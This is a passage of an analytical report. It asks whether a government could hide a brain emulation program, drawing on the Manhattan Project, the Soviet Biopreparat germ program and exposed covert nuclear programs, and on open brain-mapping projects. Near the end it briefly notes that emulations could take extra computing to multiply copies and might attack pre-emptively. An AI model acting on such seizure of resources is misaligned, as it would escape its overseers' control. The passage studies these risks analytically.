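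| Imaging | 700 | How to run the microscopes and check the pictures | No |
| Tracing and proofreading | Up to 1,000 | What a correctly traced neuron looks like | No |
| Recording from animals | A few hundred | How one kind of cell or circuit behaves | Mostly no |
| Joining the scan to the functional models | 150 | How the scan, the cell rules and the software fit together | Yes |
| Running and testing the emulation | Some of the same people | How the model should behave | Yes |

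On these figures, about one worker in fifteen on an emulation program would know its aim. Los Alamos had about one in fifty of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, because Oak Ridge and Hanford needed so many people. An emulation program would have a higher proportion of insiders but fewer of them in total. Los Alamos had four known spies among some 2,500 people, or about one in 600. At that rate, a team of 150 would have roughly a one in five chance of including a spy. This estimate is only a starting point, because the rate leaves out unidentified spies and comes from a period when many people thought of the Soviet Union as an ally.

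The other workers in an emulation program would know more than the women at the Y-12 panels, who saw only dials. A microscope operator would see neurons, and a technician would handle blocks of human brain. Both would know they were mapping a person's brain and would want to know why, so managers would have to give them a false purpose as well as withhold the real one. Unlike silence, a false purpose gives workers something to check. A technician who believes she is working on dementia may eventually ask why nobody has compared the brain with a patient's.

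Dividing the work could also ruin the scan. An engineer who thinks the aim is a wiring diagram might accept compression that risks blurring synapses, and a chemist who thinks the same might skip the stains for receptors. Groves's plants could process more uranium after a mistake, but an emulation program might need another brain and perhaps another ten years of imaging. The people who designed the staining, the microscopes and the compression would therefore need to know what the data was for, even if the people who ran the equipment did not.

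The program would probably face a crisis like the one in 1944 when it first joined the parts of the model. If the simulated cells fired too much or stopped firing, the cause could be a tracing error, a missing protein, a wrong rule for one type of cell or a software bug. The people looking for the cause would need access to everything. Anyone testing a working emulation could hardly avoid learning what it was, since it might talk like the person whose brain had been copied and tell them.

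A spy in this team could take more than Fuchs did. Fuchs could describe a bomb, but he could not carry the factories out of the country. Earlier estimates put the running model at up to 3.4 petabytes, which would fit on about 115 large disk drives, enough to fill the trunk of a car. The functional model alone would fit easily on a memory stick if it had a few hundred numbers for each of several thousand kinds of cell. A rival with its own brain scan would find the functional model extremely useful, and one that stole the full running model might need little except computers to run it.

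### What has changed since 1945

Groves depended on help that a peacetime government could not count on. Officials wrote in the project's history that people protected its information more out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers than from fear of the law. Thousands of editors complied with a censorship request that nobody could enforce. Today an authoritarian government could order its own press to stay silent, but not the foreign press. In 1944 Raper's story reached readers of one Cleveland newspaper, and the censors then kept other publications from pursuing it. A similar story online would be available to every intelligence service within minutes.

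No enemy could photograph Hanford from orbit in the 1940s, but commercial satellites would now record the construction of such a site from the start. This matters less for emulation, because the microscopes could fit in a warehouse and the computers in an ordinary data center. Commercial records are probably a bigger problem. Manhattan Project workers did not carry phones that logged their location or list their employers on public websites. In 2018 analysts noticed that a map of users' exercise routes, published by the fitness company Strava, traced the outlines of American military bases abroad. Spies can now also break into computers from another country, although a program that kept its machines off outside networks would be harder to reach.

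The war also helped hide the project. Many New Mexicans assumed that Los Alamos was working on poison gas or ordinary explosives, just as people had put the missing physics papers down to general wartime secrecy. In wartime the government could also take farmland, give the project first call on steel and labor, and borrow nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury when copper ran short. A peacetime government that did these things for a brain institute would draw attention immediately.

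Some changes since the 1940s favor secrecy. Groves had to improvise much of his system, but large governments now have permanent agencies for security clearances, classified budgets and counterintelligence. Computers can record who opens a file, which would have been useful against a spy like Fuchs, though he had a legitimate reason to read most of what he passed on. AI agents would reduce the number of programmers who had to know the program's aim. An emulation program is also small enough that it would not have to evict 3,000 people, as the army did at Oak Ridge, or house 50,000, as it did at Hanford in 1944.

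The Manhattan Project had to stay secret for only about three years, and the government chose to reveal it when announcing the bombing of Hiroshima. Six days later, the government published Smyth's official account of the project. Imaging a single human brain would take about ten years with the light microscopes described earlier, and no one could be sure that the emulation worked until after that.

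## How were later covert weapons programs found?

Defectors, exiles and agents exposed most later covert weapons programs, while satellites and air samples contributed less. American analysts, for example, had satellite photographs of Syria's secret reactor building before they knew what it was. The closest precedent for an emulation program is Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian biology institutes in the Soviet Union. Its staff worked on germ weapons for about sixteen years before one of its directors fled to Britain and described it. Western officials then visited some of its laboratories but still couldn't get a full account from Moscow.

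### Eight cases

The table covers Biopreparat and seven attempts to build a nuclear bomb. A bomb needs either plutonium from a reactor or enriched uranium, which most countries now make by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The sizes and starting dates are approximate.

| Program | Start | Size | Cover | Exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, calutrons | Early 1980s | Several thousand staff | Declared civilian research, and a "petrochemical" project name | 1991 | Inspectors after the Gulf War, with a defector's help |
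| South Africa, bombs | 1974 | Six bombs, and up to about 300 people building them | Civilian enrichment, and explosives for mining | 1977 to foreign governments, 1993 to everyone | A satellite photograph, then the president's announcement |
| Libya, centrifuges | Mid-1990s | Parts ordered for 10,000 centrifuges | Front companies abroad | 2003 | Agents in the supply network, and a seized shipment |
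| Iran, Natanz | About 2000 | Halls for about 50,000 centrifuges | Civilian nuclear power | 2002 | An exile group's press conference |
| Iran, Fordow | About 2006 | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | A military site inside a mountain | 2009 | Western intelligence |
| Syria, reactor | About 2001 | One reactor | A plain outer building with no visible power lines | 2007 | Photographs stolen from an official |
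| North Korea, Yongbyon enrichment plant | 2009, by its own account | 2,000 centrifuges, by its own account | A fuel factory on a known nuclear site | 2010 | Its own officials, who showed it to American visitors |
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | 1973 | 32,000 staff at about 40 sites | Civilian medicine and biotechnology | 1989 to Britain, 1992 to the public | A defector |

Iraq is the best example of inspections working, although they had already failed there once. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, regularly inspected its declared reactors. The inspectors missed a bomb program that was partly on the same site. Iraqi engineers were enriching uranium with calutrons, the magnetic separators that the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge, and Western analysts were not looking for them because they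 considered the method obsolete.

The UN Security Council was able to give inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq only because Iraq had lost the 1991 war. That June, a team followed trucks leaving a military site and photographed the calutrons on them while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Laboratories then analyzed particles from Iraqi equipment, and the results disproved the cover stories that officials were still telling.

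Libya bought its nuclear program from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. American and British agents had infiltrated the network, and in October 2003 the two governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. Libya, which was already negotiating in secret, gave up the program that December. Its purchases exposed it because spies were watching the seller. British and American services had also watched Khan years earlier, when he was buying for Pakistan, but they underestimated how far Pakistan had got.

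Satellite photographs helped in several cases but were seldom conclusive. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to test a bomb. Its engineers covered the shafts and went on building weapons elsewhere for about twelve years. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had made six bombs and taken them apart. Outsiders had known since 1977 roughly what the country was doing, but not how many bombs it had made.

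American analysts had noticed a large square building near the Euphrates in Syria but could not work out its purpose. In March 2007 Israeli agents copied photographs from the computer of a Syrian nuclear official visiting Vienna, and some showed a reactor under construction. The Jewish Policy Center, an American advocacy group, writes that the evidence blindsided the Bush administration. Israel bombed the building that September.

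An exile group revealed Iran's nuclear site at Natanz in Washington in August 2002, though American intelligence probably knew about it already. Western intelligence services watched a second site, Fordow, for several years without disclosing it. In September 2009 Iran, apparently having learned that its secret was out, told the IAEA about Fordow, and four days later the American, French and British leaders jointly denounced it. Rival governments can therefore know about a secret site years before their discovery becomes public.

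North Korea revealed its own enrichment plant in November 2010, when officials at Yongbyon showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos then at Stanford, a hall of centrifuges inside an old fuel factory. American satellites had photographed the roof for years. An article carried by Decision Sciences, which sells detection equipment, describes enrichment as the biggest and trickiest step in making a bomb, so it should leave the most evidence. The article contrasts it with a roomful of scientists running mathematics software on offline computers, who can easily keep a low profile. In an emulation program, the people fitting models to brain data could keep a low profile just as easily.

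### Particles, gases and other traces

Radioactive traces helped more often after someone had identified a site than before. In *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), MIT nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp reviewed the science of finding covert plants from what they release into air, soil and water. He found that nobody had yet deployed a robust detection system. Detectors were expensive and limited, the size of the signals was uncertain, and simple countermeasures could defeat detection. Kemp expected more research to help, but thought that long-term verification would have to rely on other methods. In 2018, MIT News' *Explained* reported his view that covert nuclear programs remained "a major unsolved problem".

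The American National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* similarly concluded with high confidence that inspectors could verify declared stocks at declared sites, but warned that undeclared ones could still exist.

Centrifuge plants release so little that outsiders have rarely found one by detecting its emissions. The difference between nuclear weapons and brain emulation in how easily outsiders can detect them is therefore smaller than it seemed earlier. The difference remains when inspectors can take swab samples inside a plant, where the nuclear signature is strongest.

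Stolen photographs would also be weaker evidence of an emulation program. An expert could recognize the Syrian reactor from a few pictures taken indoors, but a hall of microscopes could have an innocent purpose, so an informer would need to bring documents or part of the model. Customs officers have lists of the special steels and machine tools that centrifuge builders need, which is partly why nuclear smugglers use front companies, but no government keeps such a list for emulation.

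The remaining way to discover a program is through insiders, who would be as likely to reveal a brain emulation program as a bomb program. The Soviet germ weapons program is the best test of how long they might stay quiet.

### Germ weapons in a civilian institute

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans the development and production of germ weapons but provides no inspectors. By then the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, was already planning a much larger weapons program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo.

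Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov seems to have decided that only a weapon would bring in enough money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists told him that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons. An ambitious neuroscientist could make a government the same kind of offer today.

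Biopreparat, set up in 1973, was the civilian half of the new program. According to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, its institutes did some civilian research while providing cover for the military work. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director from 1988 to 1992, told the US Congress that he was responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities, and that over 60,000 people worked on the whole program, including its military half (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*).

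Christopher Davis, who worked on the case for Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, put the civilian side at about 50 establishments. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he said some of them made equipment and biochemicals for the rest. The network therefore needed few foreign suppliers who might have become curious. A light-microscope emulation program, with perhaps 2,000 staff, would be about a sixteenth the size of Biopreparat.

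Managers gave different explanations, which they called legends, to different people. They told townspeople and many employees that an institute made medicines or pesticides, and about 15% of its work was civilian. They told staff who handled dangerous microbes that the work was for defense against a foreign attack. Only a few people had clearance to know that its purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus research center in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance, or one in 140. In the emulation program sketched earlier, roughly one in fifteen employees would have to be told the real purpose.

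The legends fooled fewer people than those numbers suggest. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, thought only a baby could have missed the purpose of the work. Security officers also told staff that the United States was secretly doing the same thing, which gave those who guessed the purpose a reason to stay loyal. Some of the scientists Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed had found these talks crude.

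The cover could draw in even a laboratory's director, as it did Vladimir Pasechnik. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), the defense ministry offered him a biotechnology laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists. Its stated aim was to make Soviet basic research as good as the West's. He understood the real purpose only after the laboratory was running. A government could recruit a brain mapper in the same way, and for the first few years the work might be exactly what it had promised.

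### What Western services suspected

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The accident made Western governments suspicious, but it happened in the military half of the program, and they learned little from it about Biopreparat.

The Soviet Union hid the scale of its offensive program much better than its existence. Davis said that academics had cast doubt on suspicions of a program, and that intelligence staffs took a lot of criticism for them. By the mid-to-late 1980s his own staff firmly believed that the program existed and was substantial. They knew "quite a lot of the bones", he said, but lacked the detail to prove it.

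Pasechnik supplied the missing detail after he defected to Britain in October 1989, while on a trip to France. Over several months of questioning, he described institutes working on germs as strategic weapons, meant to kill the populations of distant cities. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he described a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Davis recalled that his heart sank when he read the first summary. Another of the Western officials who later visited the laboratories told PBS that other intelligence had confirmed what Pasechnik said.

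The two governments did not make this public, because neither wanted a quarrel that would weaken Mikhail Gorbachev. In the spring of 1990 their ambassadors raised it privately with the Soviet foreign ministry. Even within the Soviet government, few people knew the full extent of the program. When Alibek delivered the military's draft reply to the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, Karpov said he knew none of it was true. Gorbachev, who had received a memorandum on the program, first told Western leaders that he would look into it and later told them that there was no program.

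The public learned that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty in 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted it. Pasechnik's name first appeared in the British press in January 1993, more than three years after he defected, when he gave an interview to The Spectator (1993). A rival that discovered an emulation program might stay quiet for a different reason, to copy the work.

Alibek, who defected in the fall of 1992, had a wider view of the program than Pasechnik and had overseen some of the concealment. The World Health Organization allowed only two laboratories to keep smallpox virus, and the Soviet one was a Moscow institute with no part in the weapons program. According to Alibek, his planners wanted the stock moved to Vector, which was already working on smallpox as a weapon, so that Vector would have a legal reason to hold the virus. A brain institute wouldn't need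 such an arrangement, because research hospitals everywhere can legally keep preserved human brains.

### What visitors could and couldn't settle

In January 1991 a small British and American team spent two weeks visiting four Biopreparat institutes. Its members knew what to look for, since Pasechnik had run one of the four. But the Soviet side had used the long negotiations over the visit to clean up.

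Davis described a six-sided steel chamber at Obolensk, south of Moscow. When he asked for the lights, his hosts said the bulb had burned out. A colleague passed him a pocket flashlight, but a Soviet official grabbed it and held on for some minutes, apparently thinking it was a secret device for taking samples. Inside, the steel door was covered in dents, as one would expect if people had set off small explosions to spread germs as a mist. The hosts said workmen had hammered the door to make it fit.

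Other answers were also unconvincing. In Leningrad, officials said that machines for milling powders in a sealed container were for grinding salt. At Vector, technicians admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. Davis's group waited about an hour while their hosts telephoned around the site to decide what to say.

These visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the buildings. The team also saw physical evidence that was very hard to explain as medicine, since a vaccine factory doesn't need a blast chamber. But they found no finished weapon, couldn't freely examine documents or take samples, and couldn't tell whether the program had stopped.

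Western inspectors never got into the Soviet military laboratories. The Soviet side asked to visit Western sites in return, and the United States and Britain agreed. Davis (2014) told a congressional committee that this was a mistake, because the two countries had no germ weapons to show. Soviet visitors toured abandoned American plants in December 1991, saw rusting equipment and claimed that the United States was keeping its program in reserve. A 1992 agreement with Russia led to more visits in 1993 and 1994. Vice President Al Gore had to persuade the drug company Pfizer to let the Russians in, and the industry's anger later contributed to America's rejection of an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Talks with Russia ended in 1996.

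Historians can still describe only the part of the program that the defectors came from, Biopreparat. Zilinskas writes that the contemporary documents remain classified and that what is known comes from people who worked there. In an earlier article, he called the military part larger and more important, although Alibek says that Biopreparat had more than half the staff. They may be comparing different things.

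UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's germ weapons program through suppliers' records, a source that Biopreparat's inspectors never had. Iraq described a plant at al-Hakam as an animal feed factory. In 1995 the inspectors established from the records that Iraq had imported about 39 tons of growth medium, the broth in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed a tiny fraction of that. Iraq admitted in July that it had made germ weapons, and the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law the next month forced it to disclose much more.

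A brain institute might give itself away in the same way if it bought enough antibody to stain a whole human brain while publishing studies of samples the size of a grain of rice. But the inspectors in Iraq had the Security Council's authority to demand records and question officials. A foreign agency without that authority would have to get the invoices from the suppliers or steal them.

An emulation laboratory would also have less evidence to remove before visitors arrived. The closest equivalent to the dented door would be the running model, which staff could shut down in minutes. A visitor with a well-placed informer might know which computer to ask about, but without one would see only a neuroscience institute.

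### How often intelligence agencies get it right

Two political scientists compared old estimates of nuclear programs with what later became known, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Alexander Montgomery of Reed College, one of the two, found that the United States usually overestimates other countries' programs. An early version of his study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons, and finds overestimates much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. According to *Weapons grade*, Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, the United States overestimated the program in nine of the 16 cases. Montgomery mainly blames policy, because analysts' warnings about a country tend to become more alarming when relations with it get worse. He published the finished study with Adam Mount in 2014.

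Alexander Bollfrass studied American, British, and East and West German archives from the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority, a political science website for the public, that British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European services were wrong about half the time. Errors were usually underestimates, which had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He treats the claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion as a major exception.

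Montgomery and Bollfrass probably disagree partly because they counted different things. Montgomery judged each country as a whole, and only those suspected of seeking a bomb, while Bollfrass counted individual estimates. These can include many easy successes, such as an intelligence service correctly reporting every year that a country has no weapons. If his total includes many of those, we can learn little from his 90% figure about how quickly analysts would notice a hidden program.

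Judgments about which intelligence claims were right also keep changing. In Koch's profile, Montgomery doubts the American claim that North Korea had built up a uranium enrichment program. Within months, Hecker saw the centrifuges himself. A researcher who assessed American intelligence in the summer of 2010 would have counted that warning as a mistake, though it turned out to be largely right.

Both kinds of error go back to the start of the nuclear age. After the Second World War, as War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts, American intelligence thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and General Groves predicted it would take twenty years. The Soviets tested one in 1949. Analysts improved with practice, which nobody has had with emulation programs. Between 1957 and 1966, close to 80% of the testable American judgments about other countries' nuclear intentions were correct,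 and most of the failures came early.

Some of the patterns Bollfrass found bear directly on emulation. Analysts did worse with larger and more complex programs, which fits the case of Biopreparat. They also did worse with countries that imported a lot of their equipment, although one would expect foreign purchases to leave a trail. They did better where the IAEA had tighter inspection rules, even when inspectors only checked the accounts of open civilian plants. No such rules would apply to an emulation program.

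The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that a nuclear energy program makes a parallel weapons program more likely to be detected. Bollfrass found that analysts were more likely to misjudge countries that produced nuclear energy. Both can be right. A foreign intelligence service may have more chances to notice that something is wrong at a busy civilian site, but still find it hard to judge how far the secret work has progressed.

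In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, uses the term "hiders" for states that seek nuclear weapons and put secrecy ahead of speed because they expect an attack or sanctions if discovered. Iraq, Libya and Syria all tried this and failed, and South Africa is the only hider he credits with getting a bomb. On his evidence, hiding a nuclear program usually fails, although enemies often had strong reasons to look for these programs and the means to destroy them.

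### Programs that nobody found

Narang, Montgomery and Bollfrass could study only programs that somebody had found or a government had admitted. Their lists omit any program that stayed secret until it ended or is still running undetected, so they would make exposure look normal even if most programs were never found.

If the world eventually learns about a fraction p of all covert programs, and it has learned about n of them, then about n(1 − p)/p should still be unknown. For the eight in the table, that gives roughly one unknown program if p is 90%, eight if p is 50%, and 24 if p is 25%. We can't tell from these eight cases which estimate is right. Estimating p would require a sample of programs that did not depend on detection.

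Outsiders have searched a few countries thoroughly after a government fell or lost a war. In Iraq in 1991, inspectors found calutrons that no foreign service had identified before the war. Libya opened its weapons programs to inspectors after 2003, and foreign governments praised it. But after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had kept back. In Iraq in 2003, an American-led team of more than a thousand people searched for over a year and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. Foreign services had underestimated the weapons programs in the first two cases and overestimated them in the third.

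Three searches are far too few to estimate p, and all of them took place in countries that Western governments already distrusted. Nobody has searched the laboratories of a friendly democracy in this way, or those of a great power that had not collapsed, though these are the countries best able to afford an emulation program.

South Africa and North Korea are in the table partly because they chose to disclose their programs. Foreign agencies suspected both, but de Klerk revealed the number of South African bombs, and North Korean officials showed visitors the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. Without these disclosures, historians might still be arguing about South Africa's bombs and the building at Yongbyon. Analysts disagreed for years about whether another North Korean building, at Kangson near Pyongyang, was a second enrichment plant or an ordinary workshop.

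There is even less evidence about secret emulation programs. No government has admitted to one, no defector has described one, and no inspector has looked for one. A program that began in the past few years would probably be working on mouse brains now, with a few dozen light microscopes and a staff of ordinary neuroscientists. Biopreparat stayed hidden for sixteen years, and for most of that time it was much larger.

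## Could the program hide inside open brain research?

A state could probably hide the early years of an emulation program inside an ordinary brain institute, because scientists already do nearly all of that work in public for other reasons. Biopreparat's managers had to pass off germ weapons as medicine, but a brain institute still working on mice would have little to disguise, since its work would be real neuroscience. The cover would become less convincing once the institute began scanning a whole human brain synapse by synapse, which no open project is attempting.

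### Which stages have an innocent explanation

| Stage | Open work that would explain it | How well it would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording neurons in mice and monkeys | Research on perception, memory and drugs | Fully |
| Synapse-level scan of a whole mouse brain | A stated aim of American funders | Fully |
| Map of long-range connections in a human brain | BRAIN CONNECTS | Fully |
| Synapse-level scans of small human samples | Research on epilepsy and dementia | Fully |
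| Human-scale model with guessed wiring | Published simulations from Shanghai and Shenzhen | Well |
| Synapse-level scan of a whole human brain | A distant aim that nobody has started on | Poorly |
| Human-scale functional model fitted to one person's wiring | Virtual medical experiments, in principle | Poorly |
| Running emulation of a person | The same, if the state announced it | Not at all, if it stayed secret |

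In 2021, NIH and the US Department of Energy held five workshops on mapping whole mammalian brains. The published summary, NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Brain Connectivity Workshop Series*, makes a public case for mapping the mouse brain, with reasons from treatments for brain disorders to computers that waste less energy. It also gives an innocent reason for a large data hall, since imaging one mouse brain at a resolution of a few nanometers would produce several exabytes of raw data. The Energy Department, which also maintains America's nuclear weapons, took part as a matter of "energy, economic, and national security interests". An observer could therefore find microscopes, large computers and a ministry with military duties in a program that had no secret purpose.

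The summary lists synapse-level maps of whole mammalian brains, including human brains, among the BRAIN Initiative's top priorities. A government scanning a human brain could cite that priority as its reason. It could also borrow the summary's comparison with the Human Genome Project, whose sponsors could not foresee every use of the first genome. But other scientists benefit from a reference map only if they can use it, so the comparison would explain a publicly announced scan and would make an unannounced one look stranger.

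Dementia research would be a weak explanation for a whole-brain scan, because doctors learn about a disease by comparing many people. The microscope time needed for one human brain would be enough to image ten cubic millimeters from each of 120,000 patients.

A large brain model would not look suspicious by itself, since Chinese groups have published simulations of 86 billion neurons. Fitting such a model to one person's measured synapses would be harder to explain. Schons suggests that researchers could run some experiments on an emulation before trying them on living subjects, for example in mental health research. That is a real medical purpose, but a drug company could probably get much of the benefit from a model of one brain region.

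A running emulation could go unnoticed in a data center full of ordinary AI work, but it could hardly pass as ordinary medicine. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Stanford brain-modeling team was still waiting for its ethics board to let it recruit volunteers, who will only lie in a scanner or wear a helmet. A hospital that wanted to run a copy of a patient's mind would face much harder questions, and it would have to reveal the plan to ask permission.

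### Three open programs

The NIH program BRAIN CONNECTS began in 2023 with 11 grants, which NIH projected would total $150 million over five years, for teams at more than 40 universities and institutes around the world. It is expected to run for ten years, and the New Jersey Institute of Technology describes the first five as a time for developing the tools. One $24 million grant went to a center that will trace the connections of regions that surgeons target in deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses implanted electrodes (Columbia's Zuckerman Institute). Another funds a map of single axons in the marmoset, a small monkey (McGovern Institute, *BRAIN CONNECTS supports research projects aimed at mapping the brain’s connections*, 2023). For human brains, NIH asked applicants to map the long-range connections between regions, which is far coarser than mapping synapses.

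A human scan would not fit inside a program of this size. Even without staff, the 1,600 light microscopes estimated earlier would cost about two to three times the entire first round of grants. A mouse connectome might fit, since Schons sees a way to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

Outsiders can also see where the money goes. HigherGov, a website that lists federal awards, shows that the Allen Institute in Seattle is receiving $4,748,241 for a BRAIN CONNECTS coordination center that runs from January 2025 to the end of 2029. Since 2023 NIH has required applicants whose work will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing it.

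MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), which mapped a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, would be a harder case for a foreign analyst. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity funded much of its roughly $100 million budget, hoping that the brain's wiring would suggest better ways to build AI. The scientists recorded about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse and then imaged the same tissue in enough detail to show its synapses. Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* lists the Allen Institute, Princeton, Harvard, Baylor College of Medicine and Stanford among the participants, and gives research on Alzheimer's, autism and schizophrenia as likely uses.

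This project combined mass recording and synapse-level imaging under one management, which this report earlier counted as fairly strong evidence of an emulation program. An intelligence agency also funded it, so an analyst who found it abroad would have good reason to worry. In this case, though, those signs would have led the analyst to the wrong conclusion. The project was open, and the scientists put their data online for anyone to download in 2021, about four years before their main papers appeared.

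The Stanford Digital Brain Project, which began on November 2, 2026, is privately funded. According to The Transmitter, the money comes from the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, with an additional contribution from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. The project will collect 14,000 hours of imaging over five years, or about 140 hours for each volunteer. The team will use powerful MRI scanners to locate brain activity and a wearable helmet that detects the magnetic fields of active neurons to time it. In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, volunteers will watch and listen to everyday scenes and describe them.

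The scanners cannot show wiring, because they resolve the brain only to about a millimeter, and a cubic millimeter of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average. But Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that an AI model required to match both kinds of scan, along with people's behavior, could predict brain activity in about as much detail as invasive recordings show. If that worked, it would help with the part of a human emulation for which modelers have the least data. It is still a hypothesis, and a model can reproduce the recordings without using the brain's own mechanism.

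The institute promises to make the project's datasets and models freely available to researchers worldwide, though access to some of the data will be controlled. Stanford has not disclosed the budget, so outsiders cannot compare spending with results as they can for an NIH grant. Not disclosing a budget is common in private philanthropy and is not evidence of the project's aims.

### What a hidden purpose would look like

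No public evidence suggests that any of these three programs has a hidden purpose, but a program with one might look very similar for years.

Suppose a government opened an institute to map mouse brains and gave it fifty fast light microscopes. At the speed estimated earlier for LICONN tissue, six cubic millimeters a month each, they could image 3,600 cubic millimeters a year, or about seven mouse brains. If the institute published one mouse brain in three years, its papers would account for less than 5% of that capacity. Molecular detail might require four rounds of staining, which would raise the share to nearly 20%. New microscopes also break down and technicians spoil samples, so a director hiding a secret program could explain the remaining gap the same way an honest one would.

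Human tissue would be a better clue, but privacy is a good reason to withhold data about it. A complete map of a person's brain might eventually reveal more about them than their medical records, so any responsible institute would restrict access. The state could therefore most easily justify withholding the data that would expose its program.

An emulation program would also want long recordings from the people whose brains it later scanned, to compare the copy with the original. To an outsider, collecting them would look like a study of aging. The Religious Orders Study, run from Chicago, has tested Catholic nuns, priests and brothers every year since 1994 and collected their brains after death. A study that collected brains in the same way but published little about disease would look odd, but only to someone who had followed it for years.

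Innocent institutes would cause many false alarms. Suppose one of fifty large brain institutes is secretly working on emulation and has a wing closed to foreign visitors. If a tenth of the others also have closed wings, perhaps because they work with drug companies, a list of institutes with closed wings would have about six names, five of them innocent. If the secret program also showed a second sign, such as human data that nobody outside could see, and a tenth of the innocent institutes did too, the odds that an institute with both signs was hiding a program would be about two to one. This assumes that the two signs are unrelated. In practice, an institute that is secretive about one thing for commercial reasons is probably secretive about others, so the second sign would be weaker evidence.

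If outsiders learned that a state was imaging a whole human brain at the level of synapses, this would be much stronger evidence of a secret program than other signs, because no institute doing open research is currently making such a scan. But if several countries published human connectomes first, a secret program could image another human brain without standing out.

### What the cover would give and cost

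An open institute would recruit more easily than a sealed laboratory because its scientists could go on publishing. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thinks the most capable young AI researchers probably gain the most from showing their work, and the same is likely true in neuroscience. He adds that companies do original research in the open partly to keep up with the state of the art. The institute's staff would also hear other scientists admit what did not work, which staff in a sealed laboratory would miss.

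An open institute could also understate its progress. MICrONS published its main papers several years after finishing its dataset, and nobody found the delay suspicious. An institute that had solved mouse proofreading could publish last year's error rates and let other laboratories assume it was still struggling. Because there are no agreed standards for judging emulations, it could also describe a working model of a mouse as a promising simulation.

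The drawback is that many more people could see the work. A program like BRAIN CONNECTS depends on teams in many places sharing samples, software and data, and a partner who asked for the original images would expect to get them. Someone else could then run better software on the images and show that the institute had got less out of them than it should have. The institute could say the files were too large to send, which might be true for a whole mouse brain but would be a poor excuse for refusing a small sample.

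Taking students would make secrecy harder. Johns Hopkins APL, an applied physics laboratory that does a lot of work for the American military, also takes part in BRAIN CONNECTS. Its CIRCUIT program has trained more than 250 students from several institutions in connectomics. A laboratory used to handling classified work can keep its open projects separate. But students move on after a few months and describe their work when they apply for their next job. The managers of a secret program would prefer not to take students, though researchers at other universities would wonder why a well-funded institute took none.

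Journalists would also get in. Nine days after the Stanford project began, Chan's article in the student newspaper named several of the scientists, explained how the two scanners complement each other, reported that the ethics approval had not yet come through, and included photographs of the equipment and the research group. None of this was secret, so nobody had reason to object. The people running a hidden program would have to let reporters into the same kind of building and hope that everyone they met knew only the public story.

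A state could avoid some of these risks by keeping the open institute honest and setting up a small secret team elsewhere. The team could read the institute's papers, download its data and hire some of its graduates, and the institute's staff would have nothing to hide. This would work well for mouse brains, but the secret team would still need its own microscopes to scan a human brain, and the institute's work could not serve as a cover story for them.

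### When openness is safer

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg asked whether openness would make emulation safer for the world, and concluded that the answer probably depends on computer security. Sandberg had co-written the 2008 roadmap, and Eckersley worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights.

An emulation needs processor time. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their machines, because anyone who wants more emulated workers would have to buy or rent more computing. Emulation is more likely to upset relations between states if thieves can easily take over other people's machines. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, an emulation could use extra computing to make more copies of itself, all working toward the same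 goal, so a thousand times the resources might bring a thousand times the capacity. A human organization that grew so fast would struggle to manage its staff. Eckersley also worried that groups of emulations that feared each other might have reason to attack first.

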